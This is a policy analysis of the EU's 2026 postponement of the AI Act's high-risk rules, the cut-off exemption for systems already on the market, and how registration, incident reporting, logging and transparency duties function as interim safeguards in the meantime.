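# Interim safeguards while substantive AI rules are delayed

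## What an interim safeguard is and what it has to preserve

An interim safeguard is a light legal duty that applies while the main duties of the same law are delayed. It is needed when the people who must follow or enforce demanding rules, such as those on risk management, testing and human oversight, are not ready by the original date. For this reason, the European Union in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems in its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence from 2024. The Act treats a system as high-risk if organisations use it in a listed sensitive field, such as hiring, or if it serves as a safety component of a regulated product.

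While AI rules are postponed, companies keep selling the systems, and employers, banks and hospitals keep using them. The legislature therefore also has to decide which lighter duties should still start on time. When the EU's postponement was still a draft, the EU's board of national data protection authorities (EDPB) and the data protection supervisor for its own institutions (EDPS) invited legislators to consider keeping the original timeline for certain duties, such as transparency requirements (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

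### Substantive obligations and duties to tell or record

Substantive obligations govern how an organisation builds, tests or supervises a system. For a tool that screens job applicants, they might require the developer to check the training data for bias and the employer to put a competent person in charge of the results. Other duties only require someone to disclose or record that the tool exists, that an employer uses it, that it caused harm, or what it did on a given day.

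The distinction matters for timing because substantive obligations tend to be open-ended. Article 26 of the AI Act, for instance, requires organisations that control a high-risk system's input data to make sure the data is "sufficiently representative". Lawmakers usually leave details such as how representative is sufficient to technical standards. In the EU these are harmonised standards, and the law presumes that anyone who follows them complies. According to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard for the Act by October 2026. A company can try to comply without a standard, but it has to guess what an inspector will accept.

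Entering a company's name in a database or telling an applicant that software ranked her CV doesn't require a standard. A duty to report serious harm requires a definition of serious harm and a deadline, but the legislature can write both into the law itself.

The line is not always clear, though. Article 12 of the Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for" automatic recording. This is a rule about how to build the system, and the EU postponed it with the other design rules. Companies can easily keep records that a tool already produces, but they may find it harder to redesign a tool to produce them. Registration can also depend on the substantive rules. Statewatch's *Annex II*, a civil liberties group's copy of an earlier text of the Act, lists the declaration of conformity among the registration data. In that declaration, the developer certifies that the system meets the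 substantive requirements. A legislature that wants registration to start early has to drop such items from the form or let companies add them later.

### Four measures, and who receives the information

The AI Act contains all four measures that matter here. A tool that screens job applicants is a useful example because the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as high-risk. In the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

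Registration means entering a system and the party responsible for it in an official list. For example, a software company enters itself and its CV-ranking tool in an EU database before the first sale, as Article 49 requires. The Commission runs the database, and Article 71 opens most of it to the public as well as to national authorities. A private employer that buys the tool enters nothing. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database limits registration of use to public bodies. An authority can therefore find the seller from the list but has to ask the seller who the customers are.

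A transparency duty requires telling users, affected people or the public something about a system. For example, an employer tells applicants that software will help decide who gets an interview. Article 26 requires employers to give applicants this information, and to inform affected workers and their representatives when they use such systems at the workplace, but neither duty requires them to inform the authority.

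Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about serious harm or malfunction within a set time. For example, a provider discovers that its tool has been excluding candidates because of their ethnicity and reports this within 15 days. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists a nearly identical case as reportable. The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on the market and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. An employer that notices the problem first must tell the provider and then the authority. Article 73 shortens the limit to ten days after a death, and to two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for an infringement that harms people across several EU countries.

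Logging is the automatic recording of a system's operation, with the records kept for a set period. For example, a hiring tool records when it processed each application and what score it gave, and the employer keeps the file for at least six months. Normally only the provider and the deployer hold these records, but a provider must open them to an authority that makes a reasoned request. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which goes through the Act's record-keeping articles clause by clause, points out that the retention duty covers only logs under the company's control.

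### Application dates, cut-off rules and three kinds of delay

A law usually enters into force before all its duties apply. Each duty binds from its application date, and one law can have several such dates. Many laws contain a cut-off rule, often called grandfathering, which exempts products already on the market before the application date. The usual defence is that a company could not have designed an old product for requirements that did not yet bind it.

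Cut-off rules can make the effects of a postponement last beyond the new application date. If the legislature moves the application date and the cut-off moves with it, everything that companies sell in the meantime becomes a legacy product, meaning one placed on the market before the new rules applied. A screening tool that goes on sale a month before the new date may then stay exempt until its design changes significantly. The law firm Reed Smith notes in its summary of the data protection bodies' opinion that they had already objected in 2021 to exempting systems on the market.

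When a government announces a "delay", it may mean any of three things.

- **The whole duty is postponed.** Until the new date companies owe nothing under it, and the authority has nothing to enforce. This is what the EU did with its high-risk rules.
- **The duty applies but fines wait.** EU duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, applied from August 2025, while the Parliament's briefing dates the start of enforcement to August 2026. Companies that mean to comply begin keeping records at once. A company that does not mean to comply has little to fear for a year.
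- **Old products are exempted.** The exemption can be permanent, or it can be a short grace period. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act, gave generators of synthetic images, sound and text that were already on sale until 2 December 2026 to comply with a marking duty.

A legislature can delay fines and grant a permanent exemption in the same amendment. The exemption does longer-lasting damage to later supervision because it remains in force after the delay ends, while fines can begin whenever the law provides.

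### Four questions for every interim safeguard

An interim safeguard is useful mostly for what it will let an authority do once the delayed duties apply, or sooner if something goes badly wrong. It cannot achieve what those duties would. Four questions help determine whether a safeguard is useful in this way.

The authority needs to know which systems exist and who is responsible for them. Otherwise, it will have to start by searching the market, and it will find the well-known products first. Registration addresses this directly. The AI Act's registration database has two purposes, helping the authorities and informing the public (Recital 131).

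**Will evidence of how AI systems behaved survive?** Recital 71 treats records as a means of tracing what a system did, verifying compliance and monitoring the system after sale. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes it in its guidance for recruitment tools. For AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that investigators need activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the tools it used. The paper suggests that governments require key incident data to be kept and shared.

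**Will the authority learn of serious harm in time to act?** Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident, and the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Many governments have no equivalent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compiled 105 records on serious incident reporting, and 78 of them document that no rule exists. Only three provisions combined a reporting period with a consequence for failing to report.

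Whether the authority will have legal power over systems already in use depends on the cut-off rule and on whatever powers other laws supply, such as those against discrimination in hiring. An authority could hold a complete register, good logs and prompt incident reports and still be unable to order any change to a system already in use.

### What nobody can reconstruct later

Suppose a tool rejects an applicant in March and an authority investigates the following year. The investigators would want the application as the tool read it, the employer's instructions to the tool, the model version and the score. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank such evidence by how fast it disappears. The full text that a language model receives for one request is near the top because it usually vanishes with the request unless someone saves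 it. Logs are easy to recover if they exist, but the main difficulty is often whether they do.

Running the same CV through the tool again is a poor substitute, because the output can vary between runs and the provider may have updated or retired the model since. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider, which holds the model and its training data, traces the cause with high confidence. The firm reaches medium confidence from its logs. The regulator, which has only the outputs and a model that has since changed, cannot tell the possible causes apart. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their procedure on a body of real investigations, but the mechanism they describe is hard to dispute.

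Some evidence survives without a special duty to preserve it. An employer may still have its hiring files, and if the provider kept the old version of the tool, an authority could test it with made-up CVs. Such a test can show that the tool tends to disadvantage some group, but it will not identify the people the tool rejected.

Unreported events are harder still, because nobody may know there is anything to look for. An applicant who receives a rejection letter never sees the software's ranking. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) observes that providers and deployers may be unable to detect incidents whose effects are spread thinly over many people, so discovery depends on reports from those affected. It cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Transparency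 duties therefore help the authority even though it receives nothing under them, because people who don't know that software ranked them have no reason to complain about it.

Retention periods add to the problem. If a company keeps logs only for the six-month minimum, they will be gone when a complaint arrives in the seventh month. And where a postponement lasts longer than six months, as the EU's does, companies may lawfully have deleted the earliest logs before the main duties begin, even if logging started on schedule. The logs therefore need protection from deletion. An incident report can alert the authority in time to ask for them. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, order companies under its supervision to retain data and documents, though such an order can't recover what has already been deleted.

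By contrast, a provider that wrote no risk assessment in 2026 can write one in 2027, because it can normally still examine the system, its purpose and the training data. The later assessment may even be better, since standards and incident reports may be available by then. But it does nothing for applicants whom an unassessed tool wrongly rejected in the meantime. That harm comes from postponing substantive obligations, and registers and logs do not reduce it much.

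### Objections

Critics of interim measures can point to the burden they impose, which is small for filling in a registration form but not for monitoring a busy system. Sidhu and colleagues note that large volumes of automatic alerts need people to sort through them, and that logging user data raises privacy concerns. For a recruitment tool, the log may hold personal data about everyone who applied. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by contrast, describes incident reporting as a starting point for regulation that need not bring additional requirements. That seems right for reporting and registration but less convincing for logging, at least where a company would have to rebuild its product.

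A more awkward objection is that interim safeguards can give false reassurance. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can comply with a logging duty and still fail to support oversight. An investigator cannot tell from a log entry that gives only a time and a score whether a recruiter could have overruled the tool. Article 12 prescribes minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, so a recruitment tool's logs could well be this thin. The public may also mistake an entry in an official register for official approval. Legislators can reduce the problem by specifying what a log must contain, but the more they specify, the closer they come to needing the technical standards whose absence caused the delay.

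Another objection is that nobody will read the reports. The Commission partly concedes this in its draft guidance, where it defends limiting reports to serious incidents as a way to filter out information that authorities would not need to act on. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU definition leaves out near misses, which mature high-risk fields collect systematically to help detect danger. The strength of the objection depends on what the reports are for. If an authority has no staff to read them, they will not help it act in time, and a seven-day deadline means little. They can still help a later investigation, because they record a date and a description of the harm while the people involved remember it.

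## The European Union's 2026 postponement: what moved, what stayed and what escapes

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties were to begin in stages. The bans on certain practices came first, in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models followed that August. Most of the high-risk rules, the largest part still to come, were due on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed postponing them. The European Parliament and the Council of national ministers, which adopt the laws, agreed to a postponement, which took effect six days before the old deadline.

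### From proposal to publication

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 tied the start of the high-risk rules to a later Commission decision confirming that companies had enough support to comply. That support could be harmonised standards, guidelines or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing. After the decision, companies would have had six months for systems in the sensitive fields of Annex III, such as hiring, and longer for systems under the product-safety laws in Annex I. Without that decision, the rules would have started in December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems.

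A trigger of this kind lets the rules start early if the standards are ready, but companies can't plan for a date they don't know. Reed Smith notes that the EU's data protection authorities questioned in January 2026 whether a moveable deadline would undermine legal certainty. Parliament and Council dropped the trigger and made the two fallback dates the fixed start dates.

Lawmakers needed the delay in force before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply and would then have had to be suspended. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), a law firm's account of the deal, mentions Parliament's aim of formal adoption before that date. The last steps appear in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official name of the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position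 on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June. Their presidents signed the text on 8 July, the EU published it in its Official Journal on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

| Duties | Original application date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in the sensitive fields of Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
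| Article 50 transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| New ban on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The high-risk rules moved by 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. The delay covers three sections of the Act: the classification of systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. The only exception is a paragraph that requires the Commission to issue guidelines on classification. Because the delay applies to whole sections, it also postpones some light duties, such as the employer's duty to inform applicants under Article 26. The articles on registration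 and incident reporting are outside the three sections but depend on their classification rules.

The amendment also changed which systems the high-risk rules will cover once they start. Parliament and Council moved machinery to the part of Annex I where sector law governs AI, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of "safety component". It now excludes AI features that serve only convenience, efficiency or another non-safety purpose, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A manufacturer of a kitchen appliance whose AI feature only saves electricity probably won't have to comply with the high-risk rules.

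### Late standards and late authorities

The European Parliament and Council justify the delay in recital 40, part of the explanatory text before the articles. Standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and so were governments in setting up the national authorities that must enforce the rules. Parliament and the Council thought that keeping the August 2026 date risked adding compliance costs that outweighed its benefits.

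The standards were late. According to a presentation in the document archive of the Council of the EU, the Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In the second quarter of 2025 it issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, when most high-risk duties were due to start. The presentation projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. So even if the standards bodies had kept to this plan, many providers would have had to finish their systems before they could read the standards.

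CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write the standards, tried to catch up by allowing a draft that does well in the public enquiry to skip the final vote. The drafters then deal with any comments in the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this arrangement as exceptional and temporary.

Their first result was EN 18286, which covers the quality management system a provider needs to organise its compliance work. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* dates the adoption to 12 July 2026, less than two weeks before the postponement appeared in the Official Journal. EN 18286 is presumably the one harmonised standard the Parliament's research service counted in October. Its publication doesn't yet give companies legal protection. According to the European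 Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the law, and the presumption of compliance applies only once the standard is referenced in the Official Journal.

A quality management standard also does not settle the hard technical questions, such as how representative training data must be. Work on other standards was less advanced. According to iTeh Standards' June 2026 catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity standard was still a draft that had gone out for comment in May, with publication planned for January 2027.

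How much the missing standards matter is open to dispute, because they are voluntary. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the governments' delays were the more substantial factor, because the Act can legally apply without standards but not without an enforcement structure in each member state. That seems right as a matter of law. In practice each gap makes the other worse, since a company without a standard would want to ask the authority what it will accept, and in some member states there was no authority to ask. It is also a little awkward that the governments that were late in setting up their authorities were voting in the Council for more time.

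The 16-month delay may not be enough time to prepare. The amendment requires the Commission to have its supporting measures ready "in due time", but some of the Commission's own deadlines fall close to the new start date. Guidelines on combining the Act with product-safety law are due by 1 August 2027. A template for the plan under which providers monitor their systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules begin. Because Parliament and Council removed the link to standards, the rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished, unless lawmakers postpone the rules again.

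### What Article 50 requires since August 2026

Article 50 applies to many systems that are not high-risk. PYMNTS's *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Put Financial Institutions on Compliance Front Line* summarises two of its duties. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, sound, images or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that it is artificial. For a bank, this could mean an announcement at the start of an AI-assisted phone call and a clear label on its chatbot.

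Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they are subject to emotion recognition or to software that sorts them by biometric features. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. *AI Act State of Play* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, treats "informing the public" as a broad category that includes company reports, academic papers and government departments' social media posts as well as newspapers.

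The grace period for marking covered only generators on the market before 2 August 2026. Providers of generators launched on or after that date had to mark output from the first day. The Commission had asked for six months because providers would have to add marking to finished products, but Parliament and Council cut this to four. The grace period applied only to marking, so the provider of a chatbot already on the market still had to make sure in August that users knew they were talking to a machine. The grace period has now ended, and the marking duty covers all generators.

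All of this information goes to users, viewers and readers. When a tool ranks and rejects a job applicant's CV, she never talks to the tool and may never see its output, so Article 50 does not require anyone to tell her about it. If the employer also uses an interview chatbot, she will learn that she is talking to software, but Article 50 does not require a notice that the software scores her answers. The duty in Article 26 would help her, but it will not apply until December 2027.

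An authority learns even less, because nobody has to send it the notices, and together they don't form a list of systems or the companies responsible for them. A label on a chatbot doesn't show how often the chatbot has given harmful advice. One practical advantage for a new authority with few staff is that an inspector can check compliance with much of Article 50 from outside, by opening a website or testing an image for a mark. But the inspector has to know which websites and generators to check.

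Skadden expects national regulators, rather than the Commission, to do most of the enforcement. These may be the same authorities whose late establishment helped justify postponing the high-risk rules. A country that wasn't ready to supervise hiring tools in August 2026 was probably not ready to supervise chatbots either, although they are easier to supervise.

### Two hiring tools, ten months apart

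Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems from the Act if they are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly after that date. The 2024 text set the date at 2 August 2026. The amended text refers instead to the date on which the high-risk chapter applies, which is most naturally read as December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems. If lawmakers postpone the rules again, the cut-off will move too.

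The article doesn't specify whether "systems" means the individual copies already sold or the product itself. In recital 39, the European Parliament and Council say that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the date, it may keep selling more without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Recitals aren't binding in the way articles are, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, and this one is unusually explicit.

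Suppose a company launches a CV-ranking tool in March 2027 and sells it to one employer. A competitor launches a very similar tool in January 2028.

The first company made its sale about nine months before the cut-off. In 2029 it can sell the unchanged tool to a hundred more private employers without having assessed its risks, examined its training data for bias or built in human oversight, as the Act would otherwise require. The exemption also covers the employers, because it applies to "operators", a term that in the Act includes deployers. They are therefore exempt from the Article 26 duties to put a competent person in charge of the tool and to tell applicants about it.

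The competitor must meet all the requirements from its first sale, and its customers have to comply as well. Someone who applies for two similar jobs in 2029 may therefore receive a notice from one employer but not the other, only because one tool came out ten months earlier.

The high-risk rules would have covered both tools under the original timetable, because both went on sale after August 2026. Tools already on sale by then were exempt either way. The delay also exempts every Annex III system that a provider first sells in the 16 months between the old date and the new one.

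Providers often update their software, and an update can end the exemption. The company behind the March 2027 tool may want to replace the underlying language model, retrain the ranking on new data or add a video interview. If the change is significant, the provider must comply in full, which includes a conformity assessment to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. Recital 39 does not define "significant", and the Commission has announced guidelines on the related notion of substantial modification. Until there is a clear threshold, a cautious provider has a reason not to change an exempt tool, which could harm applicants if the change would have made the tool fairer. Changes made before December 2027 do not put the exemption at risk, so the provider can release a thoroughly redesigned version in November 2027 and keep that version exempt.

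An authority that doubts a claim to exemption must establish when the provider sold the first unit and what the design was on 2 December 2027. A dated register entry and a preserved copy of the software would let it check both quickly. Without them, it depends on the provider's own sales records and version histories, and the provider has a stake in the outcome.

The rule is stricter for public-sector tools. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has never changed. The March 2027 tool would therefore be exempt for about two years and eight months after the rules begin if it is meant for town halls, but with no end date if it is meant for supermarkets. The distinction makes some sense because citizens can't choose another tax office, although job applicants don't choose the employer's software either.

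The exemption, which the delay enlarged, also covers more of the Act than the delay does. Article 111(2) exempts these high-risk systems from "this Regulation" and expressly preserves only the prohibitions in Article 5. On a literal reading, the provider of the March 2027 tool would not have to report serious incidents, whereas the EU's medical device rules, for example, keep reporting duties for old products. Other laws still apply, so an employer that discriminates remains liable under equality law. The amendment also lets equality bodies and similar authorities keep any powers they already have to demand information. But their new right under the AI Act covers only documentation that companies create or keep because of the Act, and the provider of an exempt tool may have none.

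### The warnings about a rush to market

Some critics expected companies to use the gap deliberately. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, interviewed three of them while the amendment was still under negotiation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the cut-off rule "a loophole". He argued that the delay rewards companies for selling early, most of all when they sell the riskiest systems, because those would otherwise carry the most obligations. Caroli warned that a hiring tool, for example, "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if it is sold before December 2027, unless its provider substantially alters it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, thought that a large share of the high-risk systems sold by then would never have to comply.

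Caroli's description of the law matches the final text. The rush is a forecast, and none of the three estimated how many systems it might involve. The incentive is clear, since an early launch saves the whole cost of compliance, but its strength depends on the product. A scoring formula that a bank expects to leave unchanged for ten years is worth hurrying out, while a hiring tool built on a language model that its supplier replaces every few months would probably lose the exemption soon. Some buyers, particularly large employers that fear discrimination claims, may also prefer a tool that meets the Act's requirements. It will be hard to find out who was right without a record of which systems were on sale before the cut-off and when each was launched.

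### The arguments for and against the delay

The case for the delay rests on cost and confusion. A small company that has to certify a product before the requirements are spelled out may spend a lot of money on the wrong things, then have to spend more when the standard appears. Sidley traces the proposal to repeated complaints from industry about late standards and the cost of complying. The Commission estimated that its whole proposal, of which the delay was one part, would save between €297 million and €433 million. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks were among those pleased with the result. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European Parliament, defended the change as a clarification for companies, and The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* quotes her as insisting that the EU is "not weakening any safety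 rules".

Her defence holds for the text of the requirements, which the delay did not change, but is harder to maintain for the set of systems that will have to meet them. The Commission's proposal similarly claimed that the amendments would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they changed neither the range of regulated systems nor the substantive requirements. The March 2027 hiring tool is a counterexample. The Commission also published no impact assessment, reasoning that the changes were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare.

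Campaign groups objected to reopening the law at all. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, several European organisations argue that the Commission should have supported the Act with guidance, money, enforcement and timely standards. There was also a dispute about whom the Commission had listened to. It received 513 responses to its call for evidence in autumn 2025, and another 106 from small and medium-sized firms. Soares cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl which found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. Those figures describe access in general and don't show that the complaints about late standards were wrong. The standards bodies' timetable suggests that the complaints were justified.

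The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, supported the aim of easing the Act's practical problems but asked lawmakers to keep delays as short as possible. Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus*, written by lawyers at the firm Covington, reports that the authorities warned a delay would leave more high-risk systems permanently outside the requirements. It also reports that they wanted duties that directly protect people's rights, such as transparency, to apply on time. Parliament and Council fixed the dates and kept, in shortened form, the registration duty that the Commission had wanted to abolish for systems whose providers consider them not to be high-risk. But they delayed all the transparency duties for high-risk systems. They could have kept at least the notice to job applicants on schedule with little added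 burden.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the delay from the opposite direction. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that its faults are mostly in its design, which a new date can't fix. Her examples include the standards, which are supposed to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that suits one may be almost useless in another. She also points to the shortage of assessment bodies qualified under both the AI Act and the product-safety laws that apply to the same device. The amendment lets one body do both assessments, but this helps only if enough such bodies exist. She thinks a provider that was waiting for a standard in 2026 may still be waiting when the new date arrives.

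She also disputes that complicated rules protect people better, because uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers and money to deal with it. She gives the new ban on intimate imagery as an example of the EU fixing a specific problem well. Her argument would support rewriting the requirements more than exempting systems in the meantime. If the requirements are badly designed, an exemption based on launch date spares some companies from them without fixing the design.

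Parliament and Council could have given companies time in other ways. They could have let the high-risk duties begin in August 2026 and delayed the fines, as the EU did for general-purpose models, but companies would then have been in breach of rules that nobody could yet explain to them. Or they could have moved the application date and left the cut-off at 2 August 2026. The provider of the March 2027 tool would then have had to comply in full from December 2027. The 2024 text, read literally, already did this for products under Annex I. Its cut-off fell in August 2026 and the duties began a year later, so a product first sold in between would have had to comply from August 2027.

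The AI Act had been public since 2024 and the new date since July 2026, so the usual defence of cut-off rules, that nobody can design a product for future requirements, is weak for a tool launched in March 2027. The provider could fairly reply that it knew the rules but not the standards. That would be a good reason to give older systems a longer deadline, like the 2030 deadline for public-sector tools, but not to exempt the others indefinitely.

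## Registration, incident reports and logs under the EU AI Act

The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. It doesn't cover registration (Article 49), the EU database (Article 71), serious incident reporting (Article 73) or post-market monitoring (Article 72), which is the provider's duty to keep collecting data on how a system performs after sale. All four articles still apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. But nearly everything in them concerns high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1. It won't apply to hiring tools and the other Annex III systems until December 2027.

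### Two readings of the same date

On one reading, providers of hiring tools have had to register them and report serious incidents since August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a policy tracker, describes the registration duty as one that "formally remains applicable" from that date. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported for the news site Euractiv that companies might still have to register by 2 August, because lawmakers had not moved the registration article. The drafting gives this reading some support. Parliament and Council exempted a single paragraph of Article 6 from the delay, so it seems unlikely that they overlooked Article 49. A provider can also see without Article 6 that Annex III lists software for filtering job applications.

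The Commission reads the law differently. In December 2025 it told a Council working group that, with the high-risk chapter postponed, no system counts as high-risk while Article 6 does not apply (European Commission, *AI Omnibus Q&A session*, 2025). It said duties outside the three sections "may already apply", but have no practical effect because nobody is subject to them yet. Its example was Article 86, which lets someone affected by a decision, such as a rejected job applicant, ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in it. The Commission was describing its own proposal, but the final law left these articles in the same position.

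The Commission is probably right, because the Act has no other definition of a high-risk system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that lawmakers added definitions of small and mid-sized companies to Article 3 but none of "high-risk". Annex III introduces its list as the systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2). Other dates in the amendment are also consistent with the Commission's view. Parliament and Council gave the Commission until September 2027 to publish guidance on post-market monitoring, which would be more than a year late if the duty had begun in August 2026. The matching rules for machinery, which must cover monitoring and incident reporting, do not start until August 2028.

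The cut-off rule makes the first reading even harder to defend. A provider that registered a new tool in autumn 2026 would have done so under a law that, read literally, exempts the tool from everything except the prohibitions.

An authority would also struggle to punish a failure to register. The Act's fine for providers, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, depends on Article 16, which lists their duties and refers to Article 49. Article 16 is in Section 3, so it is postponed too. Member states can set their own penalties for other infringements, but the authority would have to persuade a court that a company had broken a duty about a class of systems that does not legally exist yet.

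Lawmakers could easily have kept the duties in force by adding one more exception, so that Article 6 applied from August 2026 for registration and incident reporting only. Providers would then have had to work out whether their products were on the high-risk list, without having to meet the requirements for products that were. The Commission could have objected that its classification guidelines were also late and that some providers would have guessed wrong. But filling in an unnecessary registration form costs a provider much less than running an unnecessary conformity assessment. The Council had notice of the problem, because the Commission had explained it six months before the vote.

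### The EU database

Providers would have had trouble registering early. Henning reported in July 2026 that the Commission would establish the database only in the second half of 2027. A Commission website for it already exists under the heading "POC", presumably short for "proof of concept". *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, the text on that site, presents it as the official database and states that providers must register. The text gives no starting date, so a company that found the page in August 2026 could easily have concluded that it was already breaking the law.

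An empty database does no harm before December 2027 if no system is high-risk until then, but this doesn't fully excuse the Commission, which Article 71 already obliges to set up the database. The new timetable is also tight. If the database opens in the second half of 2027, providers will have at most five months to get used to it before registration becomes a condition of selling. If the opening is delayed, as it was for the EU's medical device database, providers will be required to register before they have anywhere to do it.

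Once the database works, it should be a useful starting point for an authority. The provider of a hiring tool will enter its contact details, the tool's name and purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it operates, whether it is still on sale, and the countries where it is available. The Commission's text of Article 71 also requires the public entries to be machine-readable, so a researcher could download and search the whole list.

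The database does not give the "comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" described on its welcome page. Private employers enter no information about their use of a tool, and AI in regulated products such as lifts or toys is left out unless it also falls under Annex III. Member states register AI for critical infrastructure nationally, and police and migration authorities use a section that the public can't see.

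The postponement creates the largest gap. Registration comes before the first sale and the cut-off rule exempts tools already on sale, so the database will probably contain very few of the hiring tools that providers launch before December 2027. If an authority finds an unregistered tool in 2029 and the provider says it sold the first copy in November 2027, the missing entry won't show whether that is true or whether the company launched the tool in 2028 and ignored the law.

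The Commission could reduce this problem without a new law by letting providers voluntarily register exempt tools, with the launch date and a version number. Some would have reason to, because a dated public entry is good evidence for an exemption. Companies with doubtful claims would presumably not register, but their absence would help an authority decide which companies to check first.

### Systems whose providers judge them not high-risk

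A second dispute about the database was over products on the Annex III list that their providers consider harmless. Article 6(3) allows a provider to reach this conclusion if the system poses no significant risk and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for an assessment. EU officials call this the filter. Software that converts CVs into a single layout might pass it, but a tool that scores applicants on their personal characteristics can't, because Article 6(3) excludes systems that profile people.

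The provider alone decides that its system is not high-risk, before any authority has seen the product. The 2024 Act therefore required the provider to document its assessment and, under Article 49(2), to register the system in the same database as high-risk systems.

Some companies wanted the second duty removed. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), an industry paper from October, argued that registering such systems was unnecessary and recommended deleting Article 49(2). The Commission proposed the deletion the following month. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a second set of slides for the Council group, argues that ending registration would save money and remove the risk that an authority penalises a company for failing to register a product that isn't high-risk anyway. Governments asked whether the Commission had considered alternatives that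 would keep these systems traceable. It answered that it had reviewed the whole Act and found removal proportionate, which does not really answer the question.

The Commission also argued that enough protection would remain. Providers would still have to document why the filter applied and show this to an authority on request. Under Article 80, an authority can overrule the provider's classification and fine a provider that used the filter to get around the rules. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain. However, an authority can use its powers only once it knows that the product exists.

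The data protection authorities made a related objection in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), warning that deleting the duty would make providers less accountable and tempt them to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". They also pointed out that registration helps buyers. An employer choosing software can look up why the provider considers it harmless before relying on that view. A provider that has to publish its reasons also risks its reputation if they are poor, and the authorities thought this pressure suited the level of risk. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a newsletter for privacy professionals, industry largely welcomed the Commission's proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators criticised it as a possible enforcement loophole.

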